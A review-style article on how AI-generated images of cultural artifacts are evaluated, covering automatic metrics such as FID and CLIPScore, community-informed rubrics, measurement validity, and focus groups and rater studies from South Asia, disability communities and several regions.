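# Community-informed rubrics for judging AI-generated images of cultural objects

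## How generated images are judged, and what a rubric is

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces an image from a prompt, a written description of what the image should show. People use these models for advertising, illustration and slide decks, and some of the images show cultural artifacts, physical objects that carry meaning for a community, such as a garment, a drum, a racing boat or a blind person's cane. A community is any group with a shared cultural identity and the lived experience that goes with it, whether the identity is based on place, disability or something else. Models often draw cultural artifacts incorrectly. A community-informed rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring how accurate the images are, which researchers base on what community members have told them.

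A braille notetaker is an electronic device on which blind people write notes and read them back by touch. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) collected fifty images of it from five models. Four of the ten images from DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI model, showed a laptop with a screen, but dots on flat glass are useless to a blind reader. A grader who has never used a notetaker might pass such an image because it is sharp, the machine has a keyboard, and the dots look like braille. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, a language model, for grading criteria, it made much the same mistake by listing a screen as a requirement.

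So the grade depends on what the grader thinks a notetaker is. This is also true of the automatic scores, though it is harder to see there.

### Whose idea of a good image

Human ratings are the simplest method. A website shows two images from the same prompt, a visitor picks one, and software turns many such picks into a ranking of models. The ranking reflects the voters' taste and knowledge. *BAFIS* (2026) gathered votes of this kind on portraits of people in various occupations, and warns that human feedback can introduce its own biases. Most voters know roughly what a baker looks like, but few could say how the keys on a braille notetaker should be arranged.

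Votes also cost time and money, so developers lean on automatic scores. One of the best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. FID measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real photographs. The procedure, as *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) lays it out, starts by running both sets through Inception-V3, an image classifier, and taking 2,048 numbers per image from its next-to-last layer. It then fits a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to each set and computes the distance between the two curves:

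$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance for the generated images, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those for the photographs. A lower score is better.

This formula's standard for a good image depends partly on who chose the photographs and partly on ImageNet, the collection used to train Inception-V3. ImageNet's training set has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and *FLD+* (2024) argues that this makes FID less effective for content outside those classes. A more basic problem for cultural artifacts is that FID gives one score to a whole set of images, so it cannot single out the laptop. And if the photographs contain no notetakers, drawing them correctly improves a model's score little. In a typical case, *SD3.5-Flash* (2025) computes FID on 30,000 images generated from the captions of COCO, a standard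 collection of everyday scenes.

FID is unreliable even as a measure of general quality. In *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), two generators with low FIDs of 3.85 and 7.74 still produced visibly distorted faces and scuba divers. *BAFIS* also found that FID did not match its voters' judgments.

CLIPScore asks a different question, namely whether the image matches the words. It relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. CLIP converts an image into one list of numbers (a vector) and a text into another, and training pulls the vectors of true pairs together. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used this to grade captions. Researchers on image generation turn it round and grade the image against the prompt. With $c$ for the text vector and $v$ for the image vector, the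 score is

$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

where the cosine measures how nearly the two vectors point the same way, and the 2.5 stretches the usual range of values to run from about 0 to 1. On captions for ordinary photographs it did very well, tracking expert ratings more closely than older metrics that had human-written captions to lean on. It did worse on news captions, which call for more background knowledge.

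CLIPScore's standard comes from the people who captioned pictures on the web, and some objects had hardly any captions. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions of CLIP on objects that blind and low vision people had filmed with their phones. Against plain backgrounds, CLIP correctly identified 58.9 percent of everyday objects and 41.8 percent of assistive ones, with braille notetakers among the worst. Captions in three large training collections mentioned the everyday objects 16 to 17 times as often as the assistive ones. More training data raised accuracy on both kinds of object, but the gap stayed about the same.

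One detail in that study bears directly on CLIPScore. Five example photographs per object shrank the gap from 17 points to 2 on plain backgrounds, using a method that bypasses the text half of CLIP. That suggests much of the weakness lies in connecting the name to the thing, and this connection is exactly what CLIPScore measures. (In cluttered scenes a gap of nearly 15 points survived, so the image half has trouble too.)

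*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compares CLIPScore with human ratings on images of various countries' cultures. As models edited the images over several steps, human ratings of quality fell by 44.2 percent on average, while CLIPScore rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on the paper's scale. The correlation between the two was 0.42, which is moderate at best.

Some researchers have therefore moved to scorers trained on human choices. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces CLIPScore with several scorers, including PickScore, trained on real users' choices between pairs of images, and ImageReward, trained on experts' comparisons. These scorers are probably better guides to what people like. But they still average over the people who made the choices, which gives little weight to the few who have held a braille notetaker.

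The remaining method replaces the human grader with a model judge, a multimodal language model (one that reads both images and text). Johnson and colleagues gave theirs, GPT-4o, an image, the prompt and a list of criteria, and told it to return a 1 or a 0 for each criterion. This method can largely turn anyone's standard into an automatic score, but they also told the judge to rely on "Your understanding of a guide cane." The score therefore depends on both the criteria and the idea of a proper cane that GPT-4o picked up from its training data.

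### What a rubric is

A rubric here is a written list of criteria for scoring an output, each a statement that a grader can check and answer yes or no. Johnson and colleagues produced a rubric with seven criteria for a guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. For example, the handle must not curve, some of the body must be white, and there must be a tip at the bottom. An image counts as culturally appropriate only if every answer is yes.

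A rubric is more useful to a developer than a single grade, such as two stars out of five, because each failed criterion shows what is wrong with the image. For images of the mridangam, a barrel-shaped drum used in South Indian classical music, the criteria revealed different faults in models that would all have received poor grades. GPT Image-1 mostly went wrong by adding ornament to the drum's body. DALL·E 3, Flux and Stable Diffusion always left out the black disc on the drumhead.

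A rubric's criteria can come from any source. Researchers can write them themselves or ask a language model for a list, which produces a model-written rubric. The criteria can also be mistaken. If a rubric wrongly requires a braille notetaker to have a screen, a judge could apply it correctly and still get every image wrong.

### From a vague idea to a score

Political scientists knew about this problem long before AI-generated images existed. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) consider a researcher who gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the long-dominant party handed over power. Someone who objects to the score may think that the scoring procedure fails to capture the researcher's definition of democracy, or that the definition itself is poor. Better data can resolve a dispute about the procedure without resolving one about the definition.

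They addressed this by separating four levels: the idea, the definition, the scoring procedure and the scores. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same levels to generative AI under slightly different names. The levels apply to cultural appropriateness as follows.

The *background concept* is the loose cluster of meanings people give a term. For cultural appropriateness, these include accuracy, respect, freedom from stereotype, and how community members want others to see their belongings. *Systematization* narrows the cluster to an explicit definition, the *systematized concept*, and ties it to things one can observe. This step comes before any software is used. For the guide cane, Johnson and colleagues arrived at two themes. A blind person must be able to use the object, and it must not look like something that mainly sighted people use. The criteria fall under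 these themes; the ban on wooden walking sticks, for example, falls under the second.

*Operationalization* turns the definition into a *measurement instrument*. Here that is either a person with a scoring sheet or GPT-4o with its instructions, together with the rule that an image fails if it fails any one criterion. *Application* is running the instrument on actual images, which yields the *measurements*. When a member of the research team applied the cane rubric by hand to fifty images, 40 percent passed. *Interrogation* uses the results to check whether the labels mean what the definition says and whether the definition adequately captures the idea. If not, the researchers reword a criterion or rethink a theme.

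People who do not build software can take part in systematization. A cane user who disagrees with FID's notion of a good image would have to argue about the next-to-last layer of Inception-V3, but anyone who has used a cane can dispute "There must be a tip at the bottom of the cane." Wallach and colleagues argue that without an explicit definition, choices about meaning are still made, but inside the measurement instrument, where few people outside machine learning can dispute them. Crowdworkers for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, received only a high-level definition, so each had to decide privately whether, for example, a factually true generalization counts as a stereotype. A grader asked whether a picture is "culturally appropriate," with no further guidance, also has to decide privately what the term covers.

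In practice, the two debates affect each other. Wallach and colleagues expect cost and feasibility to force changes in the definition, and these changes can be larger than they look. For example, one mridangam criterion calls for drumheads of goat, cow or buffalo skin, which a photograph may not show. An engineer who removes that criterion because no judge can check it has changed the definition of a proper mridangam, perhaps without consulting any drummers. Keeping the levels separate at least makes it possible to see that the definition has changed.

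### Kinds of validity

A measurement is valid when the scores capture the ideas in the concept. Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity," and urged their colleagues to treat the various checks as different kinds of evidence for a single property. They limited the term to the fit between the scores and the systematized concept, and excluded disputes over the concept itself. On that usage, the rubric with the screen could produce valid measurements of a bad definition. Wallach and colleagues also check the definition, which suits cultural images better because the definition is often wrong.

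Several of those checks compare the scores with outside evidence, such as measures that researchers have validated. Few such measures exist for cultural artifacts, so researchers rely more on face, content and consequential validity.

*Face validity* is the degree to which a definition or an instrument looks reasonable to someone who examines it. A blind notetaker user given the rubric that requires a screen and a description of the laptop image would object at once, but a sighted engineer might see nothing wrong. Anyone can run this check, but it is subjective, so for objects like these the result depends almost entirely on whom the researchers ask.

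*Content validity* means that the definition covers the most important parts of the idea and nothing outside it, and that the instrument follows the definition. A mridangam rubric that requires a barrel-shaped body and two heads, but not the black disc, would pass an image of some other drum. How the answers are combined also matters. An image of a long white cane that is correct except for the curved handle of a walking stick meets six of the seven guide cane criteria. It would score 86 percent if the instrument averaged them, but it fails under the all-or-nothing rule. The strict rule seems closer to the view of blind participants, who regarded a walking stick as a different object with a different use.

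Content validity also covers whether people contest the concept. Participants disagreed about canes with bands of red tape, which often signal that the user is deafblind, and the researchers left tape out of the rubric.

That tape also illustrates *consequential validity*, which concerns how measurement affects people. Suppose a company added a rule against red tape on canes to the rubric and used it to filter its image library. The remaining pictures might all show excellent white canes, but the canes that many deafblind people use would be gone. Counting correct labels would not reveal this loss. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) tries to catch such effects while the definition can still be changed. It calls for getting feedback from at least one primary stakeholder and identifying which concerns bear on disadvantaged groups, and it grades the definition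 from 1 to 5, partly on how well it fits stakeholders' needs.

None of this evidence automatically applies in a new place. Wallach and colleagues want researchers to repeat the checks whenever they use an instrument in a new context. Johnson and colleagues, whose guide cane rubric came from blind and low vision people in the United Kingdom, expect that workshops in Tanzania might produce a different one.

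## What focus groups say about images of their own cultures

Rubric writers first need to know what people object to in generated images. Much of the evidence comes from focus groups, in which a few people from one culture look at images together and discuss what they see. The groups covered here voiced complaints but did not write rubrics, and some of their complaints would be much easier to turn into checklist items than others.

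### Saris, breakfasts and a love story

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, ran the first study of this kind in South Asia, with 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh. Each person attended two 90-minute sessions with others from the same country. Between the sessions, participants suggested prompts, landmarks, festivals and artists. The researchers turned these into 120 prompts and ran each one through two of four models, which included DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. At the second session, each participant reviewed four or five prompts, with four images for each.

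Some images failed to depict their subject. The prompt "Heer Ranjha," the title of a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, produced a man alone, dressed like a north Indian king. Other images replaced a smaller culture with a dominant one. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants thought the family in the "South Asian family" image was wearing Indian clothes, and images for Bangladeshi Language Day, a holiday in honor of Bengali, contained Hindi text. Other images showed a recognizable subject but repeated a trope. "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws, and a Pakistani participant missed seeing the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork.

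Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024), in *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures*, focused on India. In late 2023 they divided 25 Indians into five groups of five, mixing regions within each group to keep like-minded people from just agreeing with one another. They collected prompts from the participants and used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images from the most common ones, four at a time, while the group watched.

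One of the two faults they named is *exoticism*, which means exaggerating a few features of a culture in general pictures of it, often leaving out accurate detail. Participants saw it in street markets colored pink and neon green, and above all in saris. In the images for "Middle class Indian family," every woman wore a sari, though many of the men wore Western clothes. Participants tried to avoid this by changing the prompt, but "Indian people in Suits" gave them almost only men, and "Indian women in Suits" gave them women in saris. Naming a wealthy location didn't help either. The "Indian woman from South Bombay" still looked poor to them, although South Bombay is one of the most expensive districts in India.

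The other fault is *cultural misappropriation*. Ghosh and colleagues use the term for images that put details of one culture or subculture where they do not belong, rather than in its usual sense of outsiders taking something from a culture. Images of "Indian breakfast" heaped dishes from different regions onto one plate. The figures for "Indian dance" had the posture and dress of Odissi, a classical form from eastern India, but wore their ornaments above the forehead instead of near the back of the head, where Odissi dancers wear their headgear.

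Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so these particular failures are out of date, but the pattern seems to persist. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) found exoticism in images of Indigenous people in the United States and Australia too. It also found a deeper form in images of India's own minorities, with people from the Northeast shown in red clothes far too often. The researchers could not tell why. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 59 people from 19 countries, and in *Back to the Communities* they still describe image generators as leaning toward Western norms. They also reviewed 27 studies of culture in generative AI and list only two as community-based evaluations.

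### Disabled people

Disability communities make similar complaints, although they have no national dress or cuisine for a model to get wrong. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, Qadri and colleagues, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who found that models repeated a reductive stock figure for each disability, often one that matched a common stereotype. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what those groups saw: unhappy-looking people in wheelchairs, errors in assistive devices, and extreme pictures in the style of superhero or horror films.

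The participants in 2024 also had to keep rewording their prompts to get reasonably varied results. Mack and colleagues report that one of the participants' suggestions was for a model to answer a single prompt with several images that really differ. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) had 21 people write and edit prompts on topics of their own choosing, and found that rewording still did little to improve the images, which is roughly what the people asking for women in suits had found two years earlier.

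### Three complaints about one garment

The sari turns up in these studies again and again, and people object to it for three quite different reasons.

Some complaints are about objects shown incorrectly. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues saw what they took to be Kanjivaram saris, which come from South India, worn in a North Indian style. Anyone who knows the garment can say what should change, and an accurate image would have resolved the complaint.

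Some scenes are visual stereotypes, simplified or exaggerated pictures of a group that a model produces by default. Participants would object to the middle-class mother's sari even if it were drawn perfectly, because every woman in the set wears one. Fixing this requires changing the mix of images, and the right mix depends on the place. A Kashmiri participant in a later study explained that showing women in hijabs may count as diversity in the West but "might actually be monotony in my area." She also wanted images of Kashmir to include Muslim women without hijabs and women who were not Muslim.

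Sometimes an image is accurate but carries an unwelcome meaning. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, also the source of the Kashmiri example, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) report that women in saris called up "a typical traditional thinking about the Indian women since long ancient times." It is hard to say how to fix such an image. Its meaning depends on what viewers have seen elsewhere and what they expect outsiders to conclude. One Indian participant in the 2023 study said that people abroad frequently ask her whether India is full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*. Someone with that experience will see a picture of a poor street differently from someone without it, even if both agree that such streets exist.

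Developers who treat these complaints as one problem can easily fix the wrong thing. Kiden and colleagues describe how Google's Gemini responded to a request for Nazi soldiers with a racially diverse group. A general fix for stereotyped images had made a historical image inaccurate.

### Thin and thick evaluation

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished between thin and thick descriptions. A thin description of a wink includes only the fact that someone closed one eye, while a thick description also includes what the gesture meant, for instance that it was a signal to a friend. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz later made the distinction famous, and Qadri and colleagues apply it to grading images.

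The researchers call an evaluation thin if it compares what is observable in an image with a fixed reference, for example by measuring similarity to a set of photographs or counting skin tones to score diversity. This approach is based on the assumption that good representation is objective, stable and quantifiable. A thick evaluation starts from the community's own idea of a good depiction, uses finer categories than "accurate," takes account of context, and allows for disagreement. By this standard, both FID and CLIPScore are very thin. The researchers think such measures suit landmarks and other physical facts, but they object to using them to judge social meaning.

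The study drew on workshops with 37 people, 11 each from Sri Lanka and Pakistan and 15 from India. Beforehand, each participant wrote prompts that combined an identity with a local landmark or event, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. One of the researchers generated the images, and each participant commented on their own set alone. The groups then met for four hours to discuss the images. The researchers did not define "good" or "representation" because they wanted participants to work out the meanings for themselves.

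From the comments and discussions the researchers drew five categories of judgment. A rubric made of yes-or-no criteria can handle some of them well.

*Incorrectness* is the easiest category to judge. Sri Lankan participants could not get a correct image of the Lotus Tower in Colombo, the tallest structure in the country. There is only one Lotus Tower and nobody disputes its shape, so a criterion can describe the shape and a grader can check it. The researchers consider this category the closest to existing thin methods.

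Some kinds of *missingness* are hard to score. A criterion can require a part that every example of an object has, like the black disc on a mridangam. But the Sri Lankan participants complained about what was absent across a large number of images. They had seen no beaches, "[but] we are an island," as one of them said, and no post offices or railway stations. No single street scene needs a beach, so a rubric that scores images one at a time would not detect the omission.

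*Specificity* is whether the details belong to the particular group depicted. An Indian participant looking at images of women in saris said that a Marathi sari is a little different, and that the ones shown seemed northern and more "mainstream." Specificity works well as a criterion if the prompt names the group and whoever writes the rubric knows how that group dresses. The prompt "Indian woman" doesn't call for any one style, so a criterion that required one would make the problem worse.

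*Coherence* is about whether the parts of an image go together. In an image of the Sri Lankan new year, a participant saw Tamil clothes and lanterns that looked Chinese, but no symbol of the Sinhalese new year. Another image showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, which an Indian participant said nobody ever does. A grader who checked each element separately might find nothing wrong. Criteria can cover combinations, but someone has to think of each one first, and few people would have thought to forbid boats before seeing that image. Norms also go out of date. A participant with roots in Punjab said that her mother and grandmother had covered their heads, but that she no longer saw women doing it, even in villages.

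*Connotation* is what an image suggests beyond what it shows. "Everyone has beards in these photos," a Pakistani man complained, pointing to a man in the room who had none. The participants objected that the beards fed a Western stereotype, even though some Pakistanis do have beards. The word "everyone" also makes this partly a complaint about numbers, and counting the beards would settle that part.

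Electricity poles stand in Pakistani streets, but one participant supposed that officials and ambassadors would want them out of the picture, "but we want to have stray cats and [electricity] poles." A criterion that forbade poles would be easy to apply, but it would decide the question in favor of the officials and ambassadors, and the scores would not show that anyone had disagreed. Participants in the same workshop also disagreed about images of women in traditional clothes. One thought these represented the culture better than images of women in Western clothes, which only a small minority of women wear. Another replied that one image in four could show a woman from a modern society. This compromise again applies to the set of images rather than to any single image.

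### How far a checklist can go

The 2026 study by Mack and colleagues offers some evidence that criteria can work for meanings as well as objects. The researchers started with the 17 stereotypes that the disability focus groups had identified, kept those that could apply to a single image, and merged them into four groups. Two of the researchers then listed the visible signs of each group and coded images from DALL·E 3 for those signs in batches of 60, refining the definitions as they went.

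They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For wrongly portrayed assistive technology, which is mostly a complaint about objects, kappa reached 0.79. For images that invite pity it reached 0.75, and for extreme or superhuman images 0.74. Only images centered on healthcare or death did badly, at 0.37. (The coders gave the same answer 90 percent of the time even there. Kappa can be low in spite of that when one answer is much more common than the other.)

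So the two coders agreed about as well on whether an image invites pity as on whether it shows a device correctly. That is more agreement than one would expect from the argument about thick meanings. But the coders had written the definitions together, and they looked for visible evidence, such as a sad face or signs of pain. By those definitions, a picture of a disabled woman who is sad because her team has lost might be marked as inviting pity. The overuse of wheelchairs was dropped before coding began because no single image can show it.

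When facilitators in the thick evaluation workshops asked why an image was wrong, people in all three countries sometimes had trouble explaining and said that "there's a vibe" or "there's an energy." Qadri and colleagues conclude that such knowledge cannot always go into a rubric. This probably matters less for a single artifact than for a street or a festival, since people can point to the parts of an object and name them. Objects also have social meaning, but a criterion can sometimes capture it, as with the guide cane rubric's ban on wooden walking sticks.

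### What a small group can establish

A focus group can show that a fault exists. If someone who knows Odissi dance says the headgear is in the wrong place, and photographs of dancers confirm it, the size of the group hardly matters. Discussion also reveals the reasons for a judgment, which a score leaves out, and differences that the participants did not know about. In the Pakistani workshop, a man from Gilgit-Baltistan described celebrating Nauroz, the spring new year, for ten days with contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses. A woman from Gilgit knew it as a time for music and sports. A third participant had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. If these three had only rated a Nauroz image separately, any difference in their scores would have looked like ordinary disagreement about its quality.

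Focus group participants change their minds as they listen to each other, and one Sri Lankan participant expected that everyone would have "a more keen eye" the next time. This is useful for collecting criteria, but it means researchers cannot treat the views at the end of a session as independent votes.

Focus groups also cannot establish how often a fault occurs. Qadri and colleagues warned in 2023 that four images per prompt were too few to support general conclusions about a model's output. They had also chosen the images and adjusted the wording of the prompts in advance, to avoid wasting participants' time on failures unrelated to culture. Measuring a rate requires counting, as in an experiment described in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which found that four popular models disproportionately depicted disabled people as wheelchair users, elderly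 and sad. Focus groups cannot establish the cause of a fault either. One participant in the Indian focus groups blamed the saris in the images on training data full of women in saris. She may well be right, but the study did not test this.

The largest gap is between the participants and the communities they were meant to represent. Of the 36 participants in 2023, 17 were academic researchers, and all had to know English. Ghosh and colleagues report that images of India left out Muslims and the Northeast, but they had no Muslim participants and only one person from the Northeast. In the 2025 workshops, 14 of the 22 Sri Lankans and Pakistanis were under 25, including the man who said an image looked like "Pakistan from the 70s." An older group might have minded that image less, or might have been better able to judge whether the comparison was fair.

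Inferring anything from participants' silence is especially risky. One 2023 prompt was "A Dalit family celebrating Diwali in their house." Dalits are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, and a Dalit academic in the group saw that the images showed an upper-caste celebration. In the images for "Daily life of a Dalit person," she saw dirt and hardship but no Dalit songs or dances. Participants from an oppressed caste described these tropes in depth, while the other Indian participants did not mention them, so a group without any Dalits would probably have accepted the images.

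## Experiments comparing raters from inside and outside a culture

Qadri and colleagues report that participants in the workshops on thick evaluation expected outsiders to be poor judges of images of their countries. The participants thought tourists and other foreigners would have fixed ideas and mistake harmful stereotypes for accurate portrayals. They also doubted their own ability to judge images of other cultures, and even of some groups within their own countries.

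To test whether people inside and outside a culture rate images of it differently, researchers have to ask raters from the culture and outside raters (those from other cultures) the same questions about the same images. Few studies of generated images have done this. Most recruit only one kind of rater, so they don't show how the other kind would have answered.

### Six objects in three regions

For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected more than 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The images showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts, which exist in all three regions but often look different. Some were photographs from GeoDE, a collection of everyday pictures from around the world. The rest came from two image generators, prompted with either the object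 alone ("car") or the object and a region ("car in Africa").

After the researchers removed raters who failed quality checks, 20 remained in Africa, 17 in Europe and 23 in Southeast Asia. One rater from each region judged each item. In one task, which used 6,600 images, raters said whether the object was present. If it was, they ticked every region where they thought such objects looked similar, then did the same for the background. The other task used 15,300 sets of three images. Raters chose which of two images showed an object more like the one in a reference image, and which of the two was more appealing.

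With photographs, people living in a region were more likely than outsiders to recognize its objects and backgrounds as typical. With generated images, the paper calls the differences "more mixed." In its examples, outsiders often accepted simple cooking pots as typical of Southeast Asia, and saucy pasta or meat and potatoes as typical of Europe, when people from the region did not. Outsiders also accepted rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure as typical of Africa and Southeast Asia. Local raters were more willing to accept things that weren't distinctive, such as a car on an ordinary street.

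The data in this study support a weaker claim than later papers make when they cite it as showing that outside raters prefer stereotyped images. A rater who ticks "Southeast Asia" under a simple pot thinks that people there have similar pots, but may not like the picture. The study asked about liking in its question on appeal. Some raters were drawn to images with stereotyped backgrounds, but Hall and colleagues do not report that outsiders were drawn to them more than locals were. Raters also tended to find rusty cars and dull pots less appealing than new, colorful ones, which would count against many stereotyped images of poor places.

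The claim that outsiders more readily accept stereotypes as typical is not firmly established, because it rests on example images and a voluntary survey that 23 raters answered. Nobody sorted the images into exaggerated and ordinary ones, so the rates at which insiders and outsiders accepted stereotypes can't be compared. One rater in Southeast Asia looked for European places that were "classy or elegant," and one in Europe wrote that African houses "were not developed." But raters in all three regions used common stereotypes to explain their choices.

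Disagreements over a single image are also hard to interpret because, with only one rater per region, a split between the African and European raters might simply be a difference between two people. The regions are very broad too, so a rater in Egypt counted as an insider for every picture of Africa.

I would expect a better experiment to find the pattern in the examples, but that is a guess.

 

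Raters in Southeast Asia said that some images generated from "storefront in Southeast Asia" did not show a storefront, while outsiders said they did. Raters in Africa and outsiders disagreed in the same way about "cooking pot in Africa." An outsider checking the criterion "The image shows a cooking pot" would have passed those images, much as a sighted grader might mistake a laptop for a braille notetaker. Locals also disagreed with one another, sometimes about photographs of pots from their own region.

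Hall and colleagues recommend recruiting both kinds of rater, because a gap between their answers can reveal a stereotype. They also warn against settling disagreements by majority vote. In a design like theirs, with one local and two outsiders per image, the outsiders would decide the result whenever they agreed with each other. Automatic scoring does not easily solve the problem. When the researchers used CLIPScore to measure how well an image matched the name of a region, stereotyped images seemed to get higher scores, and generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia scored up to 5 points higher than photographs or generated images of Europe.

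### Raters who do not know the nationality

*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly a model's default images of 135 nationalities lean toward known stereotypes. The raters were not told the nationality and only had to say what they could see.

The researchers started with 1,994 attributes from an existing list of stereotypes and kept the 385 that three raters all agreed an image could show, such as "sombrero" but not "kind". They generated 15 images per nationality with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early model, using prompts such as "a photo of" a person of that nationality. Three raters checked each image against the visible stereotypes for the nationality, mixed with an equal number of random attributes. They ticked the attributes they saw and drew boxes around the evidence.

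If raters saw an attribute offered $n$ times for a nationality and ticked it $k$ times, its likelihood is $k/n$. Averaging over the stereotyped attributes and over the random ones gives two likelihoods, and their ratio is the nationality's *stereotypical tendency*:

$$\theta = \frac{L(\text{stereotyped})}{L(\text{random})}$$

On average, stereotyped attributes were three times as likely to appear as random ones, but for Nigerians the ratio was 27. Ratios this large call for some caution, because a few ticks for random attributes can change them a lot. For some groups, including Swedes and Danes, raters ticked no random attributes, so the ratio has no finite value.

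A second measure used no raters. The researchers generated images of, for example, "a poor Bangladeshi person" and "a rich Bangladeshi person," and used CLIP to compare both sets with the default images. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default images were closer to the stereotyped set. Images of rich Bangladeshis looked much like those of poor ones, whereas rich and poor Swiss people both looked different from the default. The measure is subject to CLIP's weaknesses, but the results are consistent with the experience of Indian focus groups, who had trouble generating images of women in anything other than saris.

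The study's raters identified with various nationalities, but all lived in the United States. That probably matters little for recognizing a sombrero but could matter a lot for "poor," which raters ticked for about half the images of Bangladeshis. Someone in Dhaka might see ordinary clothes where someone in Ohio sees poverty. The study had no raters in Bangladesh, so it couldn't test this. Its ranking of nationalities by offensiveness also relied on people in North America, who rated how offensive each attribute would be as a generalization about a group.

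The list of stereotypes came from *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023), which did vary where the raters lived. The researchers used language models to generate pairs of a nationality and an attribute, then asked three people living in the relevant region whether each pair was a commonly held stereotype. For seven regions, they also asked three people who identified with the region but lived in North America.

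All three raters in North America recognized the stereotype that Indians smell bad, but none of the three in the region did. Two raters in the region recognized the stereotype that Japanese people are greedy, while none in North America did. For every region compared, at least a tenth of the stereotypes were recognized only by raters in North America. Three raters per group are too few to support conclusions about any one stereotype, and the raters judged pairs of words rather than images. But both groups identified with the region, so where they lived probably contributed to the overall difference.

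This casts doubt on the idea that people from a culture are always best at spotting stereotypes about it. Someone who has never left India may not know what foreigners say about Indians, and may see nothing wrong with an image that would embarrass a relative living abroad. The Indian woman learned about the slum stereotype from people abroad who kept asking her about slums.

### People ranking images of their own culture

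Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) relied only on insiders in *SCoFT*. They retrained Stable Diffusion on fewer than 200 images per country, chosen by people who had lived there for at least five years. To test whether this helped, they recruited 51 people with similar experience of China, India, South Korea, Mexico or Nigeria.

Each survey page showed a prompt and four images in random order, one from the original model and three from retrained versions. Participants ranked the images from 1 (best) to 4 on how well they matched the prompt, how well they represented the culture, how stereotypical they were, and how offensive they were "to you personally." The researchers told participants to use their own knowledge when judging stereotypes.

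The best retrained version had an average rank of 1.84 for cultural representation and 1.91 for stereotypes, against 3.07 and 2.98 for the original. Raters in four of the five countries put the versions in the same order, and those in India only swapped the top two. But CLIPScore gave the original model the highest score. The survey is good evidence that people can disagree with software about images of their own cultures, but it provides no evidence about outside raters, who might have ranked the images the same way.

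Average ranks also varied little across the four questions, from 2.98 to 3.09 for the original model and from 1.78 to 1.91 for the best version. Retraining may have improved everything at once, or participants may have formed one overall impression of each image and repeated it four times. In the second case, the ranks would be weak evidence about stereotypes in particular.

To find a consensus, the researchers used an algorithm that gives more weight to people who tend to agree with others. They acknowledge that the algorithm can undervalue a few insightful people from a marginalized group, because it treats their answers much like random ones. It would have given little weight to the Dalit academic who objected to the upper-caste Diwali.

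Insiders can differ considerably, even in small groups. In Kiden and colleagues' workshops, two Nigerian men gave an image fairly high scores and did not find it demeaning. The only woman in the group found the same depictions demeaning and unsatisfactory. She was also the only one who still lived in Nigeria, so it is impossible to tell whether her gender, residence or personal taste explains the difference. In the South Korean group, the researchers suspected that age explained a similar split.

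### Who counts as an insider

Recent studies define cultural insiders very differently. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) screened people by location, nationality and birthplace, and used three raters for each of ten countries. *Jury Duty* (2026) required raters to identify with the culture, speak its language fluently and spend at least ten hours a week on the country's social media. It also accepted only people aged 24 to 30, to keep their cultural reference points similar. That age limit may suit images of memes and celebrities, but it would exclude a sixty-year-old drum maker from rating images of the drums he makes.

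Even nationality can be too broad a criterion for choosing people to judge images of artifacts. Johnson and colleagues recruited by state in southern India because people in Tamil Nadu would be unlikely to know the snake boats raced in neighboring Kerala. They also treated participants as experts on their own experience rather than as representatives of everyone in the state.

Other recent work pays less attention to raters' cultural backgrounds, or takes them into account without testing their effect. For *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), twelve student volunteers from the researchers' own group decided whether each item was a real societal stereotype and scored images for it. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) used nine raters with backgrounds in China, India, the United States and Korea. In the second round, people who knew the language and culture rated the images with Chinese or Hindi prompts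 or cues. This is sensible, but without matching ratings from outsiders, the study cannot show whether the assignment changed the results.

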